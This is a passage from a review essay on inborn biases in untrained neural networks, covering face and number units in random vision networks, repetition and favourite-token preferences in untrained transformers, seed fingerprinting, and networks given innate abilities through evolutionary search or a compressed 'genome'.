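An index of 1 means the two averages lie one standard deviation apart. The untrained units had an average index close to that of 158 neurons recorded in monkeys. The units responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones, and no more to scrambled faces than to other objects. They also responded to faces from several new sets of pictures. Changing the scale of the random weights made little difference.

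Other objects had selective units too. In one analysis, the team counted 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns and 7 for hands. Of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 39 had selective units, including the gazania, a garden flower. Classes with a simple, distinctive layout tended to have more of these units. The bias therefore seems to be towards certain simple visual arrangements, including the one found in faces.

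Low-level features remain a possible cause. If the faces in one collection share some pattern of light and dark that the other objects lack, a random filter could respond to that pattern, and the unit would count as face-selective only for that collection. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, tested this by choosing units with one set of images and checking them on two others with different low-level properties. The face units in the final layer kept their selectivity in networks that had learned from unlabelled photographs, but lost it in an untrained ResNet-50.

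Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, examined 20 untrained networks of four architectures and found no units that met their criterion. The criterion was far stricter than Baek and colleagues' threshold, so this is not very surprising. Their result at a looser threshold is more damaging, because some units qualified but their selectivity did not consistently carry over to new images. AlexNet was among the networks that failed. This conflicts with Baek and colleagues' success on new sets of faces. Perhaps the units Baek and colleagues found respond to a coarse layout that distinguishes faces in some image collections but not in others.

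Even if the units separate faces from objects, an untrained network seems to carry little information about a face's expression or identity. In *Challenging the Classical View*, a classifier using an untrained network's features identified expressions correctly about 16 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, and identities at most 14 per cent of the time.

Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNet to classify photographs and looked at its face units again. The units became less selective after training on images without recognisable faces, and also on ordinary ImageNet, which includes faces but has no class for them. When the team added a face class, the remaining face units became more selective, but there were fewer of them than before training.

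### Units that respond to number

Research on number units began with a network trained only to recognise objects. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) found that some of its units were tuned to the number of items in a picture. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the sample of test images was too small for so many units. They argued that one could "find" number units in any random network with that analysis.

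The following year, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, reported number units in an untrained network and presented them as a discovery. They showed the network patterns of 1 to 30 dots and looked for units whose response depended on the number of dots. They used three sets of patterns to separate number from other properties of the picture.

They also proposed how a unit could come to respond most to a particular number of dots. Some units respond more as dots are added and others respond less, and a unit in the next layer that adds the two can peak in between. For example, suppose that with n dots one input equals √n and the other equals 5 − n/6. The sum is 5.83 for one dot, 6.33 for four, 6.5 for nine and 6.33 for sixteen, so the unit responds most to nine dots. This requires no training, because random weights will combine rising and falling inputs somewhere in a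 layer with tens of thousands of units.

The mechanism helps explain why such units exist, but it also shows that they need not have much to do with number. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* that the number of items usually varies together with their density and the area they cover. An input that rises with the number of items could therefore be adding up contrast. Kim and colleagues' extra sets of patterns address this for the properties they controlled. The sample-size objection predates their study and would have to be checked against their statistics.

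### Resemblance to the visual cortex

Another approach compares whole networks with brains instead of looking for single units. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or person, then test how well the network's outputs predict the brain's responses. They normally fit a formula to make this prediction, even if the network itself is untrained.

In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared dozens of wide random networks with brain recordings from monkeys and humans. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some convolutional networks came strikingly close to classic pretrained models. These networks shrink the picture from layer to layer while greatly increasing the number of channels. However, they were far worse than a pretrained AlexNet at classifying scenes, so a network can evidently predict the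 brain's responses fairly well without being much use for recognising things. Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude in their commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, that structure alone can help to explain the match, which seems about right.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, argued that architecture contributes more than learned weights to the match between networks and the brain. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find architectures that match the brain well. Even with random weights, the selected architectures scored higher than pretrained classifiers. However, Passi (2025), in *Rapid unsupervised alignment natural image manifold*, found that a small sample of unlabelled images strongly improved a network's predictions of human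 visual cortex, so data evidently adds something that architecture alone does not provide.

How closely untrained networks appear to match the visual cortex depends partly on the method of comparison. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), Leutenegger reported that training makes networks less like V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, but later added a correction withdrawing the central finding. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger uses two sets of human brain scans to explain how untrained networks can appear to match V1 better than trained ones.

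With a fitted regression, the trained network matched V1 better than the untrained one in both data sets. The other method checks whether pairs of pictures that produce similar patterns in the network also do so in the brain. With this method, the untrained network could match better, by 0.116 in correlation in one data set, if the analysis left in a response profile common to all the trials. The comparison then mostly reflected how strongly each picture drove V1 overall, which depends on contrast. After Leutenegger removed these differences in response strength, the untrained network's advantage disappeared (the difference was −0.009).

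A baseline of only brightness and local contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. The same worry about low-level features came up with the face units. This does not refute Kazemian and colleagues, since Leutenegger tested other networks and these results concern only V1. But a score for brain resemblance means little without the score of such a baseline for comparison.

### A face unit and a newborn

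Infant primates prefer to look at face-like objects, and Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that face-selective cells may exist before experience. Looking also requires movement, so whatever detects the face must connect to the muscles that turn the eyes or head, and this connection has to work without teaching.

An untrained AlexNet has no such connection. To make it detect faces, the team trained a separate classifier on 40 labelled pictures of faces and 40 of other things. With only the face units as input, the classifier did nearly as well as with all 43,264 units in the layer. It did about equally well with units selective for other classes, so the face units were not necessary. The same procedure could have produced a detector for horns, because the experimenters chose which category to label. An infant turns towards faces without being given any labels.

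In Lorenz's terms, a face unit might help to recognise a key stimulus, but the network has no action pattern for the stimulus to trigger. Face units also vary in location between networks, because each random seed gives different filters. In animals, face-selective neurons appear in the same brain regions from one individual to the next. Baek and colleagues suggest that genes may determine where in the brain the selectivity persists.

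These units could still be the starting point for an instinct. If random wiring already produces cells that respond somewhat more to faces, evolution would not need to specify a face detector cell by cell. It could connect some of these cells to the control of eye movements and leave the refinement to experience. Baek and colleagues similarly propose that random wiring provides the initial selectivity and experience refines it, though they allow that the wiring may itself depend on a genetic programme. The idea requires the cells to respond to faces in general, not just to the faces in one collection of pictures, and the later experiments gave evidence against this.

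## Preferences of an untrained language model

Baek and colleagues had to add a trained classifier before their untrained AlexNet could detect a face. A language model needs no such addition, because it can generate text even with random weights. The text is meaningless but not uniformly random. Untrained transformers of the usual design tend to repeat themselves, whatever their seed. Some also predict one token far more often than any other, and that token normally changes with the seed.

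### Repetition

Trained language models often get stuck repeating a phrase. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found the same tendency in untrained GPT-2 networks, which could not have learned it from repetition in training text. They generated a million ten-token sequences using only two tokens, written here as 0 and 1, and drew new random weights for each sequence. A million was enough for each of the 1,024 possible sequences to come up many times.

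The complexity of a sequence here is the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. So 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2, while most random sequences score close to 10. The networks produced low-complexity sequences far more often than high-complexity ones, with the probability falling roughly exponentially as complexity increased. They could also predict the next token of a repetitive sequence better than chance, though this made their predictions on other sequences worse.

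Longer sequences make the strength of the tendency easier to see. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each of several sources. Coin tosses had an average complexity of 98.36, which is below 100 because the end of a random sequence often happens to match its beginning. Untrained GPT-2 networks of three sizes averaged between 97.99 and 98.00. With so many sequences, this gap cannot be due to chance, but it is only about a third of a token in a hundred. Pretrained GPT-2 models of the same three sizes averaged 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34. Goldblum and colleagues correctly conclude that language models prefer simple sequences with or without training, but even in the smallest model, the gap from coin tosses was about a hundred times as large after pretraining.

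Teney and colleagues found a more visible effect in the same architecture. They also drew new weights for every sequence. They started each one with a random token and generated 100 more, taking the most probable token at each step, so even a slight preference determined every token after the first. Goldblum and colleagues appear to have sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which would hide much of a weak preference.

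Over 1,000 sequences, the default GPT-2 design produced fairly compressible text, and the amount of repetition depended on the same components as in simpler networks. Replacing GPT-2's GELU activation with ReLU made the output more repetitive, while TanH and sine made it less repetitive. Scaling up the outputs of layer normalisation had the same effect as larger weights in a perceptron, and extra layers magnified the differences. Repetition is therefore typical of the usual transformer, but a transformer could be designed to avoid it.

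Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They used untrained classifiers, which put a string of bits into one of two classes, and measured each network's sensitivity:

S(f) = probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes f's output

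A network that gives every string the same class has a sensitivity of 0. Copying one of 20 bits has a sensitivity of 1/20, parity has 1, and a function chosen at random has about 1/2. When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the weights uniformly from −10 to 10, most transformers scored close to 0, and the LSTMs scored clearly higher, though still below 1/2. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower than the LSTMs'.

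They also counted how often a random network computed the parity of five bits. Among ten million small LSTMs, about one in 30,000 did. None of ten million transformers did, though the LSTMs' rate would have given more than 300. There are 2³² functions of five bits, about 4.3 billion, so ten million random choices among them would almost certainly miss parity too. The result therefore can't show whether transformers compute parity less often than a random choice would.

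Low sensitivity would help explain the repetition. If changing one input token rarely changes the prediction, then adding the predicted token to the text will often leave the next prediction unchanged. This is only a plausible link, since the classifiers did not generate text.

### A favourite token

A network whose predictions depend little on its input might make the same prediction for very different texts. To test this, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, generated 2,000 sequences, choosing every token at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000. They ran each sequence through a small untrained GPT-2 with 12 layers and recorded which token it gave the highest probability of coming next.

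If the model had no preference, its predictions would spread evenly over the vocabulary, and the most common token would appear perhaps twice by chance. The token it actually predicted most often was 58.5 times as frequent as the most common token in such a random sample, and made up nearly 6 per cent of all predictions. Li and colleagues repeated the test with other networks, seeds and input lengths. The table gives the percentage of predictions that went to the most common token.

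| Untrained network | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Same favourite at all three lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 42 | 2.60 | 4.85 | 5.20 | No |
| Small GPT-2 | 43 | 3.00 | 5.25 | 6.75 | Yes |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion weights | 42 | 3.95 | 6.20 | 6.35 | Yes |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion weights | 43 | 5.20 | 7.45 | 10.20 | Yes |
| Small LLaMA-2 | 42 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | No |
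| Small LLaMA-2 | 43 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | No |

In the GPT-2 networks, the preference was stronger for longer inputs and in the larger network. The larger network most preferred token 23,062 with one seed and token 20,694 with the other. Li and colleagues kept the table that translates between tokens and numbers fixed, so this difference came entirely from the random weights of the inner layers. But the small network with seed 42 preferred a different token at each input length.

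### Where the favourite comes from

At the last position, the network represents the text so far as a vector, a long list of numbers. It scores each possible next token by how closely the direction of this vector matches the direction of the token's own vector. If the vectors for unrelated texts all point in roughly the same direction, the same token will often get the highest score.

The usual measure of alignment is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Li and colleagues found that unrelated random inputs had an average similarity of 0.46 at the end of a 12-layer network. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions, and small perceptrons, which process each position separately. With only the perceptrons, the similarity was 0.25, and with only the attention layers, it was almost zero. So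 the perceptrons start the alignment and attention strengthens it. Across 100 networks, the token closest to the shared direction was the favourite 76 per cent of the time.

The perceptrons have this effect because their activation treats positive and negative numbers differently. Consider two unrelated inputs and one ReLU unit with random weights. Before the activation, the unit has a value u for one input and v for the other. Each is as likely to be negative as positive, so the product uv averages out to zero. ReLU leaves no negative values, so the product of the two outputs averages above zero. If u and v follow a standard bell curve,

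E[φ(u)φ(v)] = 1/(2π) and E[φ(u)²] = 1/2

Dividing the first by the second gives an expected cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one wide layer. Li and colleagues prove that the similarity rises with every further layer and approaches 1. With TanH it stays at zero, because TanH gives opposite inputs opposite outputs and the products still cancel. This fits Teney and colleagues' finding that TanH makes an untrained transformer less repetitive, and suggests that the repetition and the favourite token partly share a cause.

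Real transformers have features that change the size of the effect. GPT-2's GELU is almost a straight line near zero, where it would cause little alignment, but layer normalisation spreads the inputs far enough from zero for GELU's curve to have an effect. Residual connections reduce the alignment by helping to preserve the differences between texts.

Attention amplifies the alignment by averaging. For each position, an attention layer computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, and adds up their contributions in proportion. With small random weights these proportions are nearly equal, so the output is close to a plain average. (Bhattamishra and colleagues saw attention concentrated on a few positions instead, presumably because their weights were much larger.) Suppose that a text has T tokens and that any two representations, from the same text or from different ones,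 have a similarity of ρ. In the average, the shared part remains while the individual parts largely cancel, and the similarity between two texts becomes

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/T)

With ρ = 1/π this equals T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for a text of 128 tokens. Replacing the attention layer with a second perceptron layer would give only 0.49. Li and colleagues got the same two figures when they simulated this simplified network, which has no residual connections. The formula also explains why the preference is stronger for longer inputs. If ρ is zero, averaging has nothing to amplify, so attention layers by themselves produced no preference.

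### The LLaMA-2 exception

Li and colleagues treat their small LLaMA-2 network as evidence that the preference holds across architectures, but its results are very weak. (LLaMA-2 is a family of language models from Meta.) The most common token came up between six and nine times in 10,000 predictions. With LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most common token would come up about four or five times by chance. The p-value was about 0.03 in three of the six settings, and the most common token changed from setting to setting.

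The activation function is a likely reason. LLaMA-2 models normally use SwiGLU, which multiplies each activated number by a second number, computed from the same input with separate random weights. The second number is negative as often as positive, and its values for two unrelated inputs are unrelated. The products should therefore cancel on average, as the outputs of TanH do, and no shared direction would develop. If this is right, such a network should have hardly any preference under the mechanism Li and colleagues propose, and a strong favourite token is a feature of GPT-2-like designs rather than of transformers in general.

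### The first position

Averaging has another consequence, which does not depend on the activation. The output at position i is an average over i positions. If the contributions are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the average is

Var(oᵢ) = σ²/i

The first position averages over only itself and keeps the full variance, while position 100 averages over 100 positions and keeps a hundredth of it. Li and colleagues measured the variance in an untrained attention layer with 32 positions and found that it fell almost exactly as predicted.

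Li and colleagues connect the result with attention sinks. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which distributes its own attention across the tokens. In trained language models, many heads give a large share of it to the first token, whatever that token is. One common explanation is that a head's shares must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the attention still has to go somewhere harmless. Li and colleagues suggest that the first token takes on this role during training because it already stands out statistically.

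They tested this by training three versions of the small LLaMA-2 network on web text. They left attention unchanged in the first, multiplied its output at position i by √i in the second, and multiplied it by √(i/T) in the third, where T is the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Both factors cancel the decline in variance. They counted a head as a sink if, on average, more than a quarter of its attention went to the first token. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

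| Attention output | Sinks after training | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Common | 21.33 | 30.36 |
| Multiplied by √i | Clearly fewer | 21.95 | 28.70 |
| Multiplied by √(i/T) | Almost none | 21.02 | 30.48 |

The experiment is good evidence that the scale of attention's output affects whether sinks form, and that a model can perform about as well without them. It is weaker evidence that the cause lies in the starting state, because the multipliers stay in place throughout training and so change the architecture too. A multiplier applied only at the start of training would be a better test. Equal variance also can't be the whole explanation, because both multipliers provide it and only one removed nearly all the sinks. The multiplier that did so also shrinks attention's output in short texts, by half at position 512 and by much more at earlier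 positions, which may itself affect whether sinks form.

### What training leaves of the seed

To find out whether traces of the seed survive training, Li and colleagues trained a network on web text and compared it with its untrained state at several points. They compared the numbers in the final representation instead of the predicted tokens, because training acts most directly on the predictions. They picked the 50 numbers that were highest on average at the start and checked whether each one rose and fell on the same random inputs before and after training.

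The correlations were small and overlapped with those for a network from a different seed, but were consistently higher. This suggests that a trace remains of how the starting network responded to particular inputs. A fixed token preference adds the same amount for every input, and adding a constant does not change a correlation, so the test can't show whether the token favoured at the start is still favoured. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the result as the token preference persisting.

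A weak trace can still identify a network if there are enough measurements. Li and colleagues built a test for this, which they call SeedPrint:

1. Run both models on the same random inputs.
2. For each model, list the numbers in its final representation that are highest on average, and keep those on both lists.
3. For each of these, measure the correlation between the two models across the inputs.
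4. Check whether the correlations are higher than for two sets of purely random outputs. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a match.

They trained small LLaMA-style networks from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. The test matched all four to their own starting weights, with p-values below 0.003. It found no match in four comparisons between one seed's starting weights and another seed's trained network (the lowest p-value was 0.035), although all the trained networks had seen the same text in the same order. The test also identified versions of a network that had been trained further on children's stories or computer code. Since these networks had much the same design as the one with hardly any favourite token, the fingerprint evidently does not depend on having a favourite token.

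At a larger scale, Li and colleagues compared the pretrained model LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, with models that other developers had fine-tuned from it on up to 500 billion tokens. The test detected the relationship each time, though the p-value rose to 0.002 for the model with the most additional training. But a pretrained model shares far more with its fine-tuned versions than a random starting state does, so it is still unknown whether the seed of a 7-billion-weight model is detectable after pretraining.

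### Repetition and favourites as candidates for instinct

Both preferences are present before any training, so the first of the five questions about instinct doesn't separate them, but the second does. The tendency to repeat appears to be common to transformers of the usual design. Goldblum and colleagues and Teney and colleagues drew new weights for every sequence, so their results are averages, and an occasional network could lack the tendency. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured networks individually and found low sensitivity in most of them. The preferred token, however, differs from seed to seed, as if every chick hatched with a strong urge to approach something but the object varied from chick to chick.

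An untrained network's preference for a favourite token has a definite target, unlike its tendency to repeat. The network can repeat any token or pattern, so in Wallace's terms repetition is closer to a general capacity than to an instinct. But the favourite token is only an entry in a numbered list. The network has not yet learned anything about the word attached to that number, so swapping the words attached to two token numbers would not change its calculations.

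Low sensitivity to changes in the input, which may cause the repetition, is also useful. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on rules that depend on only a few bits of a long string, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The transformers learned the rules almost perfectly, whereas the LSTMs also fitted the wrong labels. Designers who kept the components that worked best may therefore have selected for low sensitivity without intending to. They could not have selected the favourite token this way, because it changes with each random initialisation. It has no known use to the network and seems unnecessary even for identification.

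It is harder to establish whether the inborn tendency to repeat persists after training. Pretrained GPT-2 is far more repetitive than untrained GPT-2, but its training text also contains repetition, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the inborn tendency from that of the text. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided this problem by training both architectures on 1,000 strings with random labels. Both fitted the labels, and the transformers ended up with lower sensitivity. But when they trained the networks to classify real reviews as positive or negative, the transformers' sensitivity was no longer lower.

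The special status of the first position most resembles the pattern in chicks. It is the same for every seed, it concerns one place in the text, and if Li and colleagues are right, training turns it into a lasting tendency. But their models without attention sinks predicted text about as well as those with them, so there is little reason to think that designers selected for it.

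## Networks given inborn biases on purpose

The token an untrained language model favours is an accident of its random weights. Some researchers have instead tried to give networks useful biases deliberately, usually with two nested loops. In the inner loop, which stands for a lifetime, a network starts with certain weights and wiring and performs a task, often learning as it goes. The outer loop, which stands for evolution, compares the results of these lifetimes and adjusts the starting weights or wiring of the next networks.

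In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from evolution, the outer loop. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador treats evolution as slow reinforcement learning, with number of offspring as the reward. Other things being equal, a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. Learning helps when the surroundings vary too much for a fixed behaviour. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would have to learn where the local groves are.

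If the outer loop tests a network before any learning, it favours behaviour that works without training, like that of a spider that hatches ready to hunt. Testing after a period of learning instead favours starting points from which the network learns well, even if it can do nothing useful before training.

### Wiring that works with almost any weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, looked for networks that could perform a task at birth because of their wiring alone. Their outer loop never adjusts a weight. It works as follows:

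1. Start with a population of very small networks, in which only some of the inputs connect to the outputs.
2. Give every connection in a network the same weight and run the network on the task. Do this for each of the values −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.
3. Rank the networks, usually by their average score and their number of connections, so that a larger network has to earn its extra connections.
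4. Make random changes to high-ranking networks by inserting a unit, adding a connection or changing a unit's activation function. Return to step 2 with the new networks.

The connections share a single weight because a few trials are enough to cover its range, whereas hundreds of separate weights would have far too many possible settings to sample.

Gaier and Ha used three simulated control tasks: moving a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, walking on two legs over uneven ground, and driving a car round a track. The table gives average scores over 100 trials for the best networks from the search and for ordinary hand-designed ones.

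| Task | Network | Separate random weights | Random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Selected wiring | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole | Hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking | Selected wiring | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking | Hand-designed | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving | Selected wiring | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving | Hand-designed | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

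When all its weights are set to the same random number, the selected network scores more than half as much on the pole task as it does after training. It does much worse at walking, with an average score of 51 and a standard deviation of 108. After training, the selected and hand-designed networks perform about equally well, so the built-in behaviour does not seem to hinder later learning.

The pole network has only 52 connections, few enough to see how it works. Some of them push the cart back towards the centre of the track whenever it strays. Another part of the network passes the pole's turning speed through a bell-shaped activation, which is highest when the pole is still and so pushes the cart to one side at the start. As the cart nears the edge, the push back to the centre grows, the cart slows, and the pole begins to swing. The swinging weakens the sideways push, so the cart snaps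 back and throws the pole upwards. The behaviour comes from the balance between these opposing signals, which survives when all the connections become stronger or weaker together.

Most of this ability disappears when each connection gets its own random weight, as the low scores in the third column show. Gaier and Ha explain that the signs of the weights have to be consistent, since a connection that should push the cart back to the centre will push it off the track if its sign flips. They first tried separate random weights. At one point the method seemed to work, but then they found a bug that had set all the weights in a network to the same random value. The networks are therefore "weight-agnostic" only when all their connections share one weight, which is an unusual way to choose weights.

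The networks also depend on a good deal of testing and training of other networks. The search for the pole network ran for 1,024 generations of 192 networks and tested each network with six weight values, for a total of more than a million trials. The driving network's input comes from a separate, pretrained network that reduces each picture of the track to 16 numbers.

The same search produced a network with 1,849 connections that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its accuracy averaged 82.0 per cent with a random shared weight and reached 91.9 per cent with the best shared weight. A simple linear classifier with thousands of trained weights gets 91.6 per cent, and a small convolutional network gets 99.3 per cent.

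A network can keep separate random weights and still behave usefully. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) starts with a standard network and searches for connections to remove. Gradient descent adjusts a score for each connection but leaves the weights unchanged, and the network uses only the highest-scoring connections. This finds subnetworks that work well, but each one suits a particular draw of the weights and would not help a network with another seed. The wiring that Gaier and Ha found is therefore more like a trait of a species. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) evolves the individual units instead of the connections between them. Its simpler version has 396 adjustable numbers, and the best run averaged 892 on the pole task.

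### A genome too small for the brain

Gaier and Ha's outer loop can write down every connection it selects, but evolution cannot do this for a large brain. Zador shows why with a short calculation. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, which gives the genome a capacity of at most

2 × 3 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹ bits

or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, and a complete list would need

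37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if it contained nothing else. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The bottleneck does not affect very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which neurons connect to which needs 302² bits, or about 90,000. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

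A mammal's genome must therefore contain rules for wiring instead of a wiring diagram. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a simple grid of any size. Zador suggests that the limit on genome size may even be helpful, because wiring rules that fit into a small genome are likely to be general. He points out that the genome could have been larger, since one species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours.

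Shuvaev and colleagues, among them Zador, built an artificial version of the bottleneck. Their "genome" is a small network, the g-network, that generates the weights of a larger one, the p-network (p for phenotype). Every unit i in the p-network has a label bᵢ, a string of binary digits that stands for the molecules on a neuron's surface. The g-network takes two labels and returns the weight of the connection between those units:

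wᵢⱼ = G(bᵢ, bⱼ)

Running it on every pair of connected units regrows the whole p-network. The aim is to minimise

J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the error of the regrown network before any training, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets the trade-off between them. In practice, the team fixed the size and reduced the error.

To do so, they briefly trained a p-network on its task, then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights. The g-network is so much smaller that it can reproduce them only roughly. The next p-network started from this rough copy, and the cycle repeated. They ran 500 cycles for MNIST. Over time, this produces weights that both solve the task and follow rules simple enough for the g-network to represent.

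The MNIST p-network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the largest g-network had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The p-network regrown from it recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained one. With a g-network of only 613 numbers, a 1,038-fold compression, the regrown network still recognised 79 per cent. The input units' labels encoded each pixel's row and column, which helped the g-network by making rules such as "treat neighbouring pixels alike" easy to express.

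The results on other tasks were similar:

| Task | Compression | Performance before training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 322-fold | 94% (98% when fully trained) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% (89% when fully trained) |
| BeamRider, a video game | 492-fold | Nearly that of a trained network |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9-fold | Close to that of a trained network |

The regrown networks still played BeamRider almost as well at about 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, which rewards forward speed, networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, while the regrown networks ran normally from the first episode. When the team raised gravity by half, the regrown networks did badly at first but adapted within a few hundred trials, much faster than networks that started with a copy of uncompressed trained weights. Shuvaev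 and colleagues conclude that compression discourages odd solutions that work only under one set of conditions.

A simple model illustrates what a good start is worth. If c(t) is an animal's rate of correct performance at time t, the probability p(t) that it is still alive changes as

p(t + 1) = p(t) · [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

with α as the importance of the task for survival. An animal that is right 94 per cent of the time has a risk of death of 0.06α at each step. For one that guesses among ten digits, the risk is 0.9α, or 15 times as high. In simulations the animals with inborn ability took over the population within several dozen generations. As Shuvaev and colleagues admit, this does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

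The regrown networks started out better than random ones but did not learn faster. On CIFAR-10, they followed the same learning curve from a later point. The genomes were also quite specific to their original task. With a genome for handwritten digits, networks learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than from a random start. The lower layers, though, transferred well between photographs and pictures of house numbers. When the team regrew only the first layer from the genome, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the uncompressed layer. Transferring the last two layers, which are specific to the original categories, slowed learning.

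Unlike evolution, the method makes acquired traits hereditary, as Lamarck believed they were. The g-network learns from weights that the p-network acquired during its lifetime, which Shuvaev and colleagues say is biologically unrealistic. Both loops also use gradient descent, and no population competes. The regrown network's abilities would therefore not be innate by Lorenz's later definition, because the information behind them came from training earlier networks instead of from natural selection.

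### Selection for learning ability

The Baldwin effect, proposed in 1896, is the idea that learning influences evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Animals that learn a useful skill quickly have more offspring, so later generations start life better prepared to learn it. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) introduces evolutionary conditioning, a method designed to reproduce this effect in neural networks.

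Each network inherits a full set of starting weights. Gradient descent trains it for a short time, and only then does it receive a score. The three best networks become the possible parents of the next generation, with the better ones more likely to have offspring. A child gets the weights its parent was born with, not the trained ones, plus a little random noise:

w_child = w_parent at birth + noise (standard deviation 0.01)

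Learning can therefore affect which networks reproduce, but not what they pass on.

Midler and Pan Vazquez first tried this on the task of balancing a pole that starts upright, for at most 1,000 time steps. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent and networks selected by an ordinary genetic algorithm, without any learning, both kept the pole up for the full 1,000. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, the network kept it up for 5.28 steps on average, which was not significantly different from an untrained network's 6.88. But when they gave the networks random positions of the cart and pole, the conditioned network's pushes were distributed much like those of the network from the successful genetic algorithm and very unlike those of the untrained network. It also pushed in the same direction as the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

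Midler and Pan Vazquez tested the speed of learning on a second task, in which a network learns facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. The conditioned networks' error stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations, but they learned faster when the researchers then trained them. Networks without conditioning took 1,597 passes through the data to exceed 99 per cent accuracy, while those conditioned for 4,000 generations took 148. Networks usually learn to tell plants from animals before they learn to tell birds from fish, but the conditioned networks learned the distinctions at all levels at once.

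If the populations had 100 networks, as in the ordinary genetic algorithm, with 100 passes for each network, evolving this faster learning took 40 million passes over the 4,000 generations and saved about 1,450. That rules out the method as a way to save on training, but it is no objection to using it as a model of evolution, which was also extremely wasteful.

In 2026 the journal eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in its original form with two public reviews. Both reviewers found the question interesting but had serious doubts about the experiments. One considered it implausible that evolution could pass on a full set of weights, which is also Zador's point about the genome. That reviewer also wanted selection for a range of tasks related to survival instead of a single problem.

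The more damaging objection is that nobody knows how much of the result is due to selection. The first reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that simply go through short training, random noise, more training and so on. A closer comparison would keep everything about the method the same but choose the parents at random. It is needed because the noise builds up. After 4,000 generations, noise alone would give the weights a spread of about

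0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63

while the starting weights all lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Larger weights can change the speed of learning by themselves. Shuvaev and colleagues saw something like this when they shuffled the weights of a regrown network. Its performance fell to chance, but it still learned markedly faster than an ordinary random network.

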